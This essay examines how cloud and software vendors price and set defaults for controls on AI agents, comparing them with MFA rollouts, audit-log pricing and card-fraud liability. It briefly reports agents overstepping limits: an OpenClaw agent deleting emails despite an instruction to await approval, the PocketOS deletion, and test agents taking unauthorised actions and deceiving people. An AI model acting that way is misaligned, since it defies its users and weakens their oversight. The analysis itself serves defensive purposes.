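Microsoft's marketing for these products is unusually blunt. *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses* (Firoz, 2026) reports that Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whoever made them. Gallot argues that developers train models to get results, so models sometimes reach a goal by means nobody wanted. The PocketOS deletion shows that this worry is reasonable. But Microsoft sells agents as well as the controls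 for them, so it profits from both customers' enthusiasm for agents and their fear of them. Revenue from controls gives it more reason to publicise the danger and work on the controls than to make agents so safe by design that nobody needs them.

### Charging for each use

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges for agent controls mostly by use. Its agent service, Bedrock AgentCore, includes a feature called Policy that became generally available on 3 March 2026. Customers write rules about which tools an agent can use and with what inputs. A gateway checks each of the agent's tool requests against these rules and either allows or refuses it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the rules sit outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without rebuilding the agent.

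A March price list in *AgentCore Gateway + Policy の料金を整理する* (2026), by the Japanese cloud company Serverworks, puts each check at $0.000025 and a million tool calls through the gateway at $5. A check therefore costs five times as much as a call, but both are very cheap. If the invoice agent made 2,000 calls a month, the firm would pay five cents for the checks and one cent for the calls. A company making 200 million calls would pay $5,000 for the checks and $1,000 for the calls. AWS promises no upfront cost in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025), so the small firm gets the same control as the large one. However, the firm needs somebody who can build an agent on AWS, which rules out many small firms regardless of price.

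AWS provides some controls at no extra charge, including its basic permission system, according to AWS's *Identity and access management for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. It charges per request for its agent identity service unless customers use it through the gateway or AgentCore's own runtime, according to Tutorials Dojo, a training company. Customers who run their agents on AWS therefore get the safer way of handling passwords and tokens for free, which gives others a reason to move there.

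AWS can afford to charge little for safety controls because they help it sell computing. In *AWS re:Invent takeaways* (Faye, 2026), the analyst John Furrier argued that agents are the cloud's new customers, but that enterprises want provable security before they deploy them. AWS executives made a similar case in *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026), crediting visibility and automated reasoning, a way of checking rules mathematically, with moving AI into production. The executives have something to sell, so their word is not strong evidence, but the reasoning is sound. If a bank would spend $50,000 a month on computing for agents but refuses to start without a control, AWS should build the control even if the control earns nothing directly.

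This incentive is strongest for controls that decide whether a deployment goes ahead, and weaker for controls that matter only after something has gone wrong, such as detailed logs. According to its documentation, Google Cloud doesn't charge for its basic permission system or for records of administrative changes, such as the creation of a new account, which are always on. For most services, records of who read a customer's data are off unless the customer turns them on, and they cost $0.50 a gibibyte beyond a monthly free allowance. On AWS's price list, one copy of the records of administrative events is also free, while records of individual data operations, such as reading a stored file, cost $0.10 per 100,000.

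| Control | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permissions or identity | No extra charge | No extra charge | Agent identity included |
| Limits on an agent's tools | $0.000025 a check | Basic permissions free | Agent 365 licence |
| Log of data an agent read | $0.10 per 100,000 events | By volume after a free allowance | Agent audit logs listed as both free and paid |

An agent that copies a payroll file makes no administrative change, so the copying would probably not appear in the free records on AWS and Google Cloud. Turning on the paid records for a small amount of data costs very little, but the customer has to know about them before the theft. Microsoft's FAQ lists audit logs for agent activity both as an included feature and as one that needs a licence, so it is harder to tell whether Microsoft charges extra for them.

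Companies that sell only identity and access software can't recover their costs by selling computing. The best known is Okta, whose Auth0 business sells a product for agents. For ordinary single sign-on, Okta long charged $2 per user per month but required a contract of at least $1,500 a year, so a ten-person firm had to pay $1,500 for use that would have come to $240. A minimum like that can exclude small customers even when the price per user looks low.

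There is a market for separate products. The directory *Agent identity & authorization* (Agent Security Index, 2026) lists 16 tools for giving agents their own limited access, 14 of them purely commercial. One of them, Keycard, charges $500 a month for 100,000 transactions and $1 for each further thousand. AWS would charge about $3 for 100,000 tool calls with a policy check on each. The products are not equivalent, because Keycard also issues short-lived credentials for other companies' systems. But a specialist will struggle to compete on price with a cloud vendor that uses controls to sell its other products.

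Larger companies have already bought four of the 16 businesses. One, Astrix Security, stopped selling new standalone licences after Cisco acquired it. A control that starts as a separate product can therefore end up in a larger bundle. Investors still see an opportunity. Infisical, which keeps real credentials away from agents, raised $40 million in October 2026. Competition can also lead vendors to include new controls at the existing price. Another specialist, Aembit, added controls for employees' personal agents in October 2026 at no extra cost to existing customers.

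Companies that buy several controls also need a way to resolve conflicts between them. Krista Case, an analyst at theCUBE Research, asked which system would have the final say if two security platforms gave conflicting decisions about what an agent should do. Okta and other vendors have formed the Blueprint Alliance to design a shared architecture (Gayton, 2026, *AI agent governance takes shape at Okta's Oktane event*). A shared architecture would make specialists' products more useful, but a vendor with a complete suite has less to gain from making the parts interchangeable.

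### The surcharge for single sign-on

Business software companies have long charged extra for a security feature called single sign-on, which lets employees log in to many applications through one company account. When an employee leaves, the employer closes that account, which ends the person's access to all the connected applications. Without single sign-on, somebody has to remember every application the person used.

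Many vendors offer single sign-on only in their enterprise plans. GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, has charged $4 per user per month for its Team plan and $21 for its Enterprise plan, which adds single sign-on in the form most companies use. A ten-person firm that wanted it would pay $210 a month instead of $40, and couldn't pay less by declining the Enterprise plan's other features. Rob Chahin listed many such price jumps on his website, *The SSO Wall of Shame*, and argued that any company with more than five employees needs single sign-on.

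Vendors have a reasonable defence for charging extra for single sign-on. It creates support work, and large companies value it most, so putting it in the top plan lets vendors charge more to customers who can pay more. If vendors had to include it in every plan, they might raise the price of the basic one, and small firms that never used the feature would help pay for it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found in *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024) that smaller businesses also struggled with the technical work of setting it up, so removing the surcharge would help only some of them.

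The defence is weaker for agents. A firm with five employees can manage without single sign-on because it has few accounts to close. But a hijacked agent can empty that firm's bank account as easily as a large company's, and the small firm is less likely to have a security team to notice. The need for a control depends on what an agent can access, so a customer's budget is a bad basis for deciding who gets one.

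This history gives no sign that customer demand removes such surcharges quickly. Small firms that go without single sign-on rarely leave the vendor over it, and large firms pay for it, so vendors have good reason to keep the surcharge.

### Paying to detect a break-in

Microsoft's experience with audit logs shows the risk of charging customers for a security feature they need to detect the vendor's own mistakes. In the spring of 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge access tokens. The tokens let them read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

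The State Department discovered the break-in that June. It had paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of each time someone opened a mail item, and its staff had written a rule to flag unusual access. Customers on cheaper plans didn't get that log, so they had no equivalent way to notice that someone was reading their mail. After the State Department alerted Microsoft, the company could investigate and warn the other victims.

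The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated serious cyber incidents, found in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The panel recommended that cloud companies record all access to customers' business data, give customers those records at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months by default.

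Microsoft had already started to change its pricing, as CISA had pressed it to do. In July 2023, about a week after it disclosed the attack, it promised to give customers on cheaper plans access to more of its logs. By February 2024 it had made the additional logs available to all US federal agencies that used its audit system, whatever they paid, and had extended the standard storage period from 90 to 180 days.

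Charging by tier worked in one sense. The revenue gave Microsoft a reason to build a useful log, a demanding customer bought it, and that customer's discovery helped everyone else. But most of the victims were simply lucky to share a vendor with the State Department. Microsoft also moved quickly to include the logs at no extra charge once the break-in had made the surcharge embarrassing and the government had objected, which suggests that their cost had not been the main reason to restrict them.

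Microsoft was at fault in this case, since customers had no say in how it protected its signing key. A vendor that charges for logs earns money from customers who want to check on it, and avoids some embarrassment because customers who don't pay can't check. This is a reason to treat logs differently from products such as tools that help customers write better rules for their own agents.

### Whether buyers can tell a good control from a label

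Selling controls leads to better controls only if customers can tell which ones are better, as with Akerlof's used cars. The privacy seals that websites once displayed are a good test of this, because companies paid for the seals and visitors could hardly check whether a site's practices justified its seal.

Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared websites with and without trust seals. Edelman started with more than half a million sites that customers of a large US internet provider had visited. Ratings of the sites' trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems downloaded programs from each site to look for spyware and gave each site a unique email address to see which ones led to spam. Edelman also checked which sites had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier.

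Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it (5.4% compared with 2.5%, by SiteAdvisor's measure). Edelman argues that a dubious site gains more from a seal than a site people already trust, and that TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep the dubious ones out. The pattern held when he looked only at more complex commercial sites, so it did not arise simply because TRUSTe's customers did more business online and had more chances to misbehave.

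Certification can work better than this. The Better Business Bureau had stricter entry requirements for its privacy seal, and sites with that seal were slightly more trustworthy than average. TRUSTe's rules were weak, and in 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission also accused it of skipping the promised yearly review in more than 1,000 cases. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. Like the evaluators Anderson distrusted, it earned its fees from the companies it certified.

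Edelman studied privacy and spam, and the buyers of agent controls are businesses rather than casual website visitors. But the conditions that made TRUSTe's seal misleading could recur if vendors start to advertise agents or controls as "trusted", "governed" or "secure", because the companies with the most to hide would gain the most from the label.

Buyers of agent controls have little independent information so far. The Agent Security Index checks its entries against vendors' sites, their code or other public sources, which can show that a product exists and what its maker promises. In November 2026, it listed the lab result for all 16 of its identity and access tools as "pending", so customers could use it to compare features and some prices, but not to find out which tool stopped the most attacks.

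Agent providers also disclose little about safety. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) reviewed public information on 30 prominent agents and asked the developers for corrections. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Developers of the others may have relied on tests of the underlying language model, but a model that behaves well in conversation can still do damage when it has access to a company's files and a payment card.

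Some of these companies may have run tests without publishing them, and the index describes the market at the end of 2025, when many of today's agents didn't exist. Even so, without published results, customers and vendors have to guess how much a control would save. Customers might pay for protection against an agent that rarely fails, or decline to pay for protection against a worse agent because it has a better reputation.

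### What large buyers can test and negotiate

Large companies can run a trial before they buy, ask for evidence, and hire specialists to attack a system, so they don't have to rely on labels. They can also refuse to sign until the vendor fixes the problems they find. Some may have to ask for particular controls because their insurers require them. A vendor that wants a contract worth millions has good reason to cooperate.

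A company can test the gateway on AWS, for example, by telling an agent to use a forbidden tool and checking whether the gateway refuses. BeyondTrust, a security vendor, lets customers run a new policy against records of past sessions to see which actions it would have blocked. This also helps reduce friction, because customers can spot rules that would block legitimate work before enforcing them.

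Microsoft's risk score is harder to test because, as with a filter for hijacked agents, a few staged attacks won't show how it would respond to a new method. A month with no high scores could mean that the agents did nothing risky or that the system missed something.

Even a very large buyer can't inspect everything. The State Department could test its mail log and write its own rule, but it had no practical way to find out that Microsoft had failed to protect a signing key. The hackers also read the mail of the secretary of the Commerce Department, another large customer.

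Small customers benefit from large customers' demands only when the vendor gives both the same product. When a cloud company fixes its shared gateway for a bank, every other customer gets the fix. A vendor that sells in tiers can instead satisfy the bank by adding a feature to the top plan, so a ten-person firm on a cheaper plan doesn't get it. Usage-based pricing like AWS's makes controls available to more customers, because they don't have to buy a large package to get one control. Even then, a control protects only the customers who know it exists and turn it on.

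## What default settings do, and why vendors choose them

The default is the setting that applies unless a customer changes it, and most don't. Two vendors can therefore offer the same control at the same price but protect very different numbers of people, if one turns it on by default and the other leaves it off.

The best evidence on default settings comes from logins. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. Google calls it two-step verification, and GitHub calls it two-factor authentication. MFA checks people rather than agents, but it is a useful precedent because several large vendors first made it optional, later turned it on for customers who hadn't asked for it, and published figures.

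Few Microsoft customers used MFA while it was optional. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) puts use at under 2% of monthly users when Microsoft first offered MFA to every customer of its online office software. After years of promotion, the most optimistic measure was 9%, according to Alex Weinert, who worked on identity security at Microsoft (*Introducing security defaults*, 2020). He thought small businesses and individual developers wanted the shortest path to working email or a first application, and would leave the security settings alone until after a break-in.

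A vendor competing for customers has good reason to keep sign-up short. Each extra step loses a few people who were only trying the product. Some of those who stay will lose the phone they need to log in and call support. If the vendor bills for usage, a setting that refuses requests also reduces its revenue. A strict default inconveniences every customer from the first day, while the losses it prevents would come later and affect only a few customers, who may have to bear most of them. But a vendor can also choose a permissive default in good faith, because it doesn't know what each customer has built and a strict setting might break it.

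### What happened when vendors changed the login default

In October 2019 Microsoft introduced security defaults for new organisations. They require everyone to register for multi-factor authentication (MFA), ask for the second proof of identity mainly when someone signs in from a new device or app, and block older sign-in methods that don't support MFA. Microsoft includes them at no extra cost, though it steers customers on paid tiers towards the more flexible Conditional Access system.

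By January 2020 Microsoft had turned security defaults on for more than 60,000 new organisations, and over 5,000 others had opted in. Only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to use Conditional Access. About 99% therefore kept the defaults, though few had chosen them. These are Microsoft's own counts, but they are good evidence that a default changes which protections customers have.

It is harder to tell how many break-ins the defaults prevented. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reports that more than 30 million organisations were using them by May 2022, and that these suffered 80% less compromise than Microsoft's organisational customers overall. That figure compares different organisations rather than the same ones before and after. Those using the defaults were mostly newer, so they may have had fewer forgotten accounts for attackers to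 find. But the overall figure includes organisations using the defaults, so the gap would be larger if they were compared only with those not using them.

Weinert also reports that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts had no MFA. Most accounts had no MFA anyway, so the 99.9% figure doesn't measure how much MFA reduces risk. If 9% of all accounts used it and only 0.1% of hacked ones did, an account with MFA faced about 1% of the risk of an account without it. If 2% of all accounts used it, the figure is about 5%. The difference is large in both cases, but organisations that chose to turn on MFA were probably more careful in other ways, so MFA probably explains only part of it.

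Google's figures partly avoid this problem, because Google enrolled people who hadn't volunteered. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reports that Google had turned on two-step verification for over 150 million people, and that 50% fewer of their accounts were compromised. 9to5Google adds that the comparison was with people Google hadn't enrolled. But HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) reports that Google began with accounts that already had suitable settings, and those may have been harder to hack to begin with.

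Google's 50% reduction is well below the 95% or more that Microsoft's figures imply. The two companies have different customers and face different attacks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction if customers who were already careful had inflated Microsoft's figure. Google's result suggests that the default has a real effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain without a published method.

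GitHub went further and made two-factor login compulsory for many code contributors. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of those who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled, and that use among all active contributors rose by 54%. This is evidence that people will accept a strict rule, but GitHub published no figures on stolen accounts, so it is unclear whether the rule stopped attacks.

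GitHub's results are more informative about friction. Its support tickets about two-factor login fell by a third when it required millions of people to set it up, although a company would expect such a requirement to bring more calls for help. Account-recovery tickets that needed a lot of staff time fell by 54%. GitHub had spent a year on research and design first. For example, it asked people to check their second factor 28 days after setup, and a quarter of users used that check to reconfigure their accounts instead of getting locked out.

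Microsoft had a similar experience when it set a minimum level of security for personal accounts such as Outlook and Xbox. Weinert reports that between 2014 and 2019 account retention rose by more than 10%, and the share of people who could recover a password without help rose from under 20% to over 90%. Many other things changed in those five years, so the security rules may not have caused the rise in retention, but they didn't drive customers away in large numbers.

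The worked example earlier assumed that 2% of customers would leave over a new control. If every GitHub contributor who failed to enroll had left, the loss would have been about 5% of those under the requirement. Some had probably only delayed, since others were still enrolling. Many would have found it hard to leave because the projects they work on are on GitHub. A small vendor whose customers can leave more easily, and which can't afford a year of design work, might lose a larger share of them.

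Another reason to be careful with all these results is that a vendor would have little incentive to publish figures showing that a strict default had lost it customers.

### Safer settings for people than for programs

Amazon's storage service keeps files in containers called buckets. Buckets have always been private by default, but a customer could make one public to the whole internet, even by mistake. In 2018 AWS added a setting called Block Public Access, which overrides any attempt to make a bucket public, and turned it on for new buckets created on its website. According to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), buckets created through its programming interface or command line would get the same default only from April 2023.

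For more than four years, buckets created through the website had safer defaults than buckets created by a program. Railway's undo window had the same gap, since it at first worked only in the dashboard. Vendors probably protect the website first because a person can read a warning and change the setting, while a script fails if its request is unexpectedly refused. But agents mostly use the interfaces built for software, so this approach leaves them with the weaker default.

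AWS's *Heads-Up* explains that a customer who needs a public bucket can still create a bucket as usual and then delete the block, which takes one command and a particular permission. An agent with this permission can delete the block too. A default therefore restrains an agent only if the agent's token doesn't allow it to change the default. Mercury's agent card meets this condition because the agent can't raise its own spending limit.

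AWS said the change applied its recommended practice automatically. It gave no figures on exposed data before or after the change, so we can't tell how many leaks the new default prevented.

### Snowflake, before and after the thefts

Snowflake sells a cloud service that companies use to store and analyse large amounts of data. In 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of many of its customers, including the ticket seller Ticketmaster and the bank Santander. TechTarget quotes the security company Mandiant, which investigated, as saying that the affected accounts did not require MFA and that many of the passwords had gone unchanged for up to four years. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that might have been exposed.

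Snowflake said that the investigators had found no evidence of a flaw or break-in in its platform, and that the campaign had targeted users who logged in with only a password. But it had not given its customers an easy way to protect themselves. ITPro's *New Snowflake security policies mean admins can now enforce mandatory MFA* reports that Snowflake first let administrators require MFA for all their users in July 2024, about two months after the breach. Until then, a customer that relied on Snowflake's passwords and wanted its employees to use MFA had to persuade them one by one. Snowflake also began to prompt users to set up MFA, but they could dismiss the prompt, which returned within three days.

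The causal argument here doesn't depend on statistics, because the thieves had valid passwords and a second proof of identity would have stopped anyone who had only a password.

Snowflake made MFA the default for accounts created from October 2024. That December, as part of a voluntary pledge to CISA, it promised to block password-only logins for everyone by November 2025, but it missed that date. Snowflake revised the schedule after customers complained that the original milestones were too complex, and its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* puts the last stage between August and October 2026. Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026) describes a tool that customers could use to extend their own deadlines. Keboola, whose product runs on Snowflake, told users in *Action Required* to expect the last stage from 7 September 2026, more than two years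 after the thefts.

Snowflake also exempted trial accounts, where a login step is most likely to put off a new customer. Microsoft applied its security defaults even to trials. Snowflake's exemption could be reasonable because a trial account may hold little worth stealing, but some customers test a product with real data.

Service accounts, which programs use to log in, were among the slowest to fix. A program can't answer a prompt on a phone, so the customer has to replace its password with something safer, such as a cryptographic key or a short-lived credential, and update every script that used the password. Snowflake created a temporary account type that let older programs keep their passwords in the meantime. Agents are also programs that log in. A customer can give an agent a password quickly, but removing it takes longer once other systems depend on it, so a vendor can introduce scoped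 access most easily before its customers have built much around agents.

### Why new customers get the strict setting first

Microsoft, AWS and Snowflake all started with customers or storage that had no history.

| Vendor and setting | New accounts or storage | Existing accounts or storage |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: MFA | October 2019 | From June 2022, with a right to opt out |
| AWS: public access blocked | 2018 on the website, April 2023 through software | No change |
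| Snowflake: MFA | October 2024 | In stages, the last due by October 2026 |

It is rational for a vendor to protect new customers first, because they have no existing setup that a strict setting could break. Older customers have scripts and habits that it could disrupt, and an account manager to complain to. But older accounts usually hold more data. Weinert acknowledged that organisations which had joined Microsoft before October 2019 remained vulnerable unless they turned on the protections themselves. When Microsoft extended the defaults to older customers, it chose those who had never changed their security settings and skipped those still using old sign-in methods, because the change would have broken something for them. Administrators could postpone the change for up to 14 days or decline it.

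Xero also narrowed its permissions for new apps first. This gives some reason for optimism about agents, since most businesses have only recently connected one and a strict default would break fewer working systems now than in a few years.

The vendors had different reasons for changing. Snowflake acted after a highly publicized breach. Microsoft had years of its own data on attacks and had already tried similar rules on personal accounts. GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* explains the company's worry that an attacker who takes over one developer's account could tamper with software that many others use. CISA's pledge gave Snowflake a public deadline but could not enforce it. European Union law is starting to require secure defaults for some products. Customer demand hardly figures among these reasons, and Snowflake's customers pressed it for a slower schedule.

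### What personal agents may do before they ask

A personal agent has at least two defaults. One determines whether a customer has the agent at all, and another determines what the agent may do without asking. One can be stricter than the other.

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. A dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. By default, it looks through its user's connected apps in the background for ways to help, using read-only tools (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). The user decides what else it may do alone. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can write their own rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

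Purchases have the strictest default. OpenAI's digital wallet gives a Dots agent a payment token instead of the card number, and the user must review the items and approve the total with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time, and Stripe has similar plans for its own wallet, so the approval requirement may only be a cautious start.

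The default for who gets an agent is much looser. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that until 18 November 2026, employees of organisations on the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans could use Dots only if an administrator had enabled them. From that date, Dots are available unless the administrator opts out. If administrators are as passive as Microsoft found them to be, many organisations will have agents without anyone having decided to adopt them. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason to prefer this default, since more people will use the product.

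The way an agent signs in can matter as much as either default. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now log in to websites through a password manager. This is convenient because it works even on sites that haven't built a way for agents to connect. But as with any shared password, this may look to the website like an ordinary login by the customer, so any limits have to come from OpenAI.

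For apps that connect to ChatGPT in the usual way, OpenAI has a general set of permission levels that predates Dots. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four:

- ask before reading or changing anything
- read freely, but ask before making changes
- carry out low-risk actions without asking
- carry out all supported actions without asking

The third level applies unless another setting overrides it. Sending an email, deleting a file or buying something may require further review. The account-wide menu doesn't include the fourth level, but a user may be able to choose it for a single app.

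Other products have stricter defaults. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says that the company's Work agent stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in another system. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a similar default for agents that a company builds for its staff, but the person who builds the agent can relax it. The employee who decides how often the agent must ask for approval may therefore be the same one who wants it to finish quickly.

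By contrast, OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, was designed without safety or security guardrails, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. It still spread quickly in the United States and China, though Chinese authorities soon restricted its use in banks, government agencies and state-owned companies. Early users of open-source software are not typical customers, but OpenClaw's popularity is evidence that many people will choose a capable agent over a cautious one.

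In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, she reported that it deleted emails anyway. Her instruction couldn't prevent this because the agent still had permission to delete emails. A read-only mailbox token would have stopped it. If an agent provider sets no limits, the only limits are the defaults set by the mailbox, the bank and the cloud host.

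Extensions, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, can often act with all of the user's access. In *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, Kostakis Bouzoukas (2026), who works on platform governance, cites a malware scanner's discovery of hundreds of malicious extensions in a public marketplace. He proposes that an extension should by default receive only the permissions it needs, and that risky actions should run in a limited mode that prevents rapid repetition. Marketplaces have a reason to resist, since they attract users by offering many extensions and developers by asking little of them. Bouzoukas wants consumer-protection agencies and public-sector buyers to push for these duties, which suggests he doesn't expect marketplaces to adopt them all on their own.

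### Permissions that agents hold but don't use

The invoice agent needs to read mail. If it also has permission to send and delete mail, it won't use those permissions unless an error or an attack causes it to. The customer gains nothing from them and has no reason to notice them before that happens.

The vendor knows what each token allows and can record what the agent does with it, so it could point out permissions the agent doesn't use. Snowflake already does something like this for ordinary accounts. ITPro reports that one of the scanners Snowflake released after the thefts looks for accounts with excessive privileges and for users who haven't logged in for 90 days. But customers still decide whether to act on a scanner's warning, and the record of optional MFA suggests that many won't.

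A stronger default would remove any permission that an agent hasn't used for, say, 90 days, and let the customer restore it. This would work well for an agent that reads invoices every week, but it would break one that prepares the annual accounts, and the vendor would have to handle the complaint. The vendor could reduce the damage by warning the customer first, or by exempting jobs that run on a known schedule.

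Personal agents are a more awkward case. OpenAI says Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and it sells them partly on their ability to spot useful work before anyone asks. Access that such an agent hasn't used for months is part of the product, because the agent might have good reason to open an old contract or a travel booking. Read-only tools are a sensible compromise because they let the agent look around without changing anything, but they do little for privacy, since the agent can still leak what it reads.

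A customer can also believe that access is narrower than it is. OpenAI's permission levels control when ChatGPT asks for approval, but OpenAI warns that changing them doesn't revoke access that a connected service, such as an email provider, has already granted. Someone who tells ChatGPT to ask before every action may therefore leave in place a token that can send and delete mail. A thief who stole the token could use it without triggering ChatGPT's approval requests, and only the email provider's own limits would apply.

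### Why more prompts may not mean more safety

People who see the same question all day, and nearly always answer yes, tend to stop reading it. Because of this approval fatigue, an extra prompt can reduce the attention people give to all the others, so asking about everything is not necessarily the safest default.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 200 actions a week and one of them is harmful. If it asks the user about all 200, the user reads only 10% of the requests properly, and so has a 10% chance of catching the harmful one. If it asks about only the 20 actions that look most consequential, the user reads 80% of the requests properly. If the harmful action is on that shorter list 70% of the time, the user has a 56% chance of catching it. The shorter list is better as long as it includes the harmful action more than one time in eight.

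The result depends on how well someone sorts the actions. An agent provider can judge from the conversation what the user wanted. An infrastructure vendor often knows more about the consequences, such as whether a payment goes to a new supplier or whether a deleted file is recoverable. If deletion is reversible, the vendor can drop the deletion prompt and save the user's attention for payments.

The share of permission requests that users approve is a poor measure of fatigue. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 99%, and a user who never reads anything approves 100%. To tell these users apart, a company would have to insert occasional test requests that a careful person would refuse, and count how many are approved.

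Prompts also fail if they wrongly describe what the agent is about to do. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 cases, including attempts to deceive real people. Test results don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, but these are a reason for the vendor to write the prompt from the request it has received instead of repeating the agent's account.

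Login defaults worked partly because Microsoft asks for a second proof of identity mainly when something has changed, and the user knows the answer to "is this you?". An agent may ask many times an hour whether a command is safe, which a small-business owner often can't judge. The success of login defaults is therefore better evidence for defaults that need no repeated decisions, such as a spending limit, an undo window or read-only access, than for one that requires approval before each step.

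A vendor may still prefer approval prompts, because they cost less to build than an undo function and can shift blame to the customer. Once the customer clicks "allow", the audit log records their approval, even if they gave the action little thought.

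## What card fraud shows about moving liability

A vendor would have more reason to prevent a loss if it had to pay for it whatever the customer had clicked. Payment fraud is a good test of this idea because card networks, courts and governments have moved losses from one party to another several times, and central banks have published figures on what happened next.

### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

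By the early 1990s, bank customers in both countries were complaining about withdrawals they said they had never made. Whether the bank or the customer bore the loss depended on which of them had the burden of proof. In the American case Judd v Citibank, Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals, and the bank replied that she must have made them. The judge ruled that Citibank could not rely on the claim that its systems were infallible, because this put "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reports that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove fraud by the customer.

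British banks told customers who reported fraud that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. A new code of banking practice later put the burden of proof on the banks, but this changed little. According to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*, the banks thought they had met this burden by stating that their computers were working and that they knew of no fraud at that time and place. Customers could hardly rebut this, because the banks held the records.

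Anderson found that British banks spent more on security than American banks, even though American banks bore the losses from fraud. British banks bought hardware security modules, locked-down computers that keep customers' PINs secret even from the bank's own programmers. Most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software, and some put cameras in cash machines in high-risk areas such as New York and Los Angeles. Anderson concluded that British banks bought the modules mainly to cite as evidence when they fought customers' claims. American banks couldn't use the modules that way, so they generally saw no point in buying them.

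The American banks' restraint makes sense, because false claims by customers cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year, too little to justify a large security programme.

British banks also lost information by denying claims. Branch staff turned complainants away, so the banks had no central record in which to spot a pattern. When bank employees stole cards and PINs, they usually withdrew the money near the victim's home, which the banks took as a sign that the customer had been careless. One bank had a police constable prosecuted after he complained about six withdrawals totalling £460. It emerged at the trial that other customers were disputing another 150 to 200 transactions, none of which the bank had investigated. In June 1992 a government minister said that errors affected at most two in three million withdrawals. The official figure rose to one in 34,000 because of pressure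 from a lawsuit, and Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000.

Anderson later wrote that American banks had much less fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where customers had to prove their case. This comparison is weaker than his account of what the banks bought. He was advising customers who were suing the British banks, and he relied on interviews with former bank staff and criminals, statements from victims, and published work. These sources are good for learning how thieves got in, but not for comparing fraud rates. The countries also differed in other ways, and Anderson noted that losses in many places stayed low until organised crime took an interest in cash machines. His work is therefore good evidence that a company which can deny claims will buy security that helps it deny them, but it can't show how much fraud the American rule prevented.

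### The chip-card rule of October 2015

A magnetic stripe gives a shop's terminal the same data every time, so a thief can copy it onto a blank card. A chip generates a new code for each payment, which makes a copy nearly useless at a terminal that reads chips. Britain had nearly finished switching to the chip standard, EMV (named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa), by 2006, but the United States had barely begun by 2015.

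The card networks promoted chip cards in the US through a liability shift, a rule that moves a loss to the party that did not adopt a stated security measure. No US law required chips. Before the shift, the issuer, the bank that provided the card, generally paid for fraud in shops. The Chicago Fed's *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (2015) explains that from 1 October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card would fall on whichever side still relied on the magnetic stripe.

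| Customer's card | Shop's terminal | Who paid for counterfeit fraud before | Who paid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Issuer | Issuer |
| Chip | Stripe only | Issuer | Merchant |
| Chip | Reads chips | Issuer | Issuer |

Liability changed for only one of the four combinations of card and terminal, but that gave both banks and shops a reason to adopt chips. A bank that issued chip cards could pass counterfeit losses to any shop without a chip terminal, and a shop could pass them back by installing one. To recover a loss without suing, the bank files a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The shop's payment processor then takes the money from the shop's account, and the shop gets it back only if it successfully disputes the chargeback.

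Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that chip payments rose from under 5% of in-person credit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, with a similar rise for ordinary debit cards. The latest share for all US cards is 93.51%, according to Digital Transactions.

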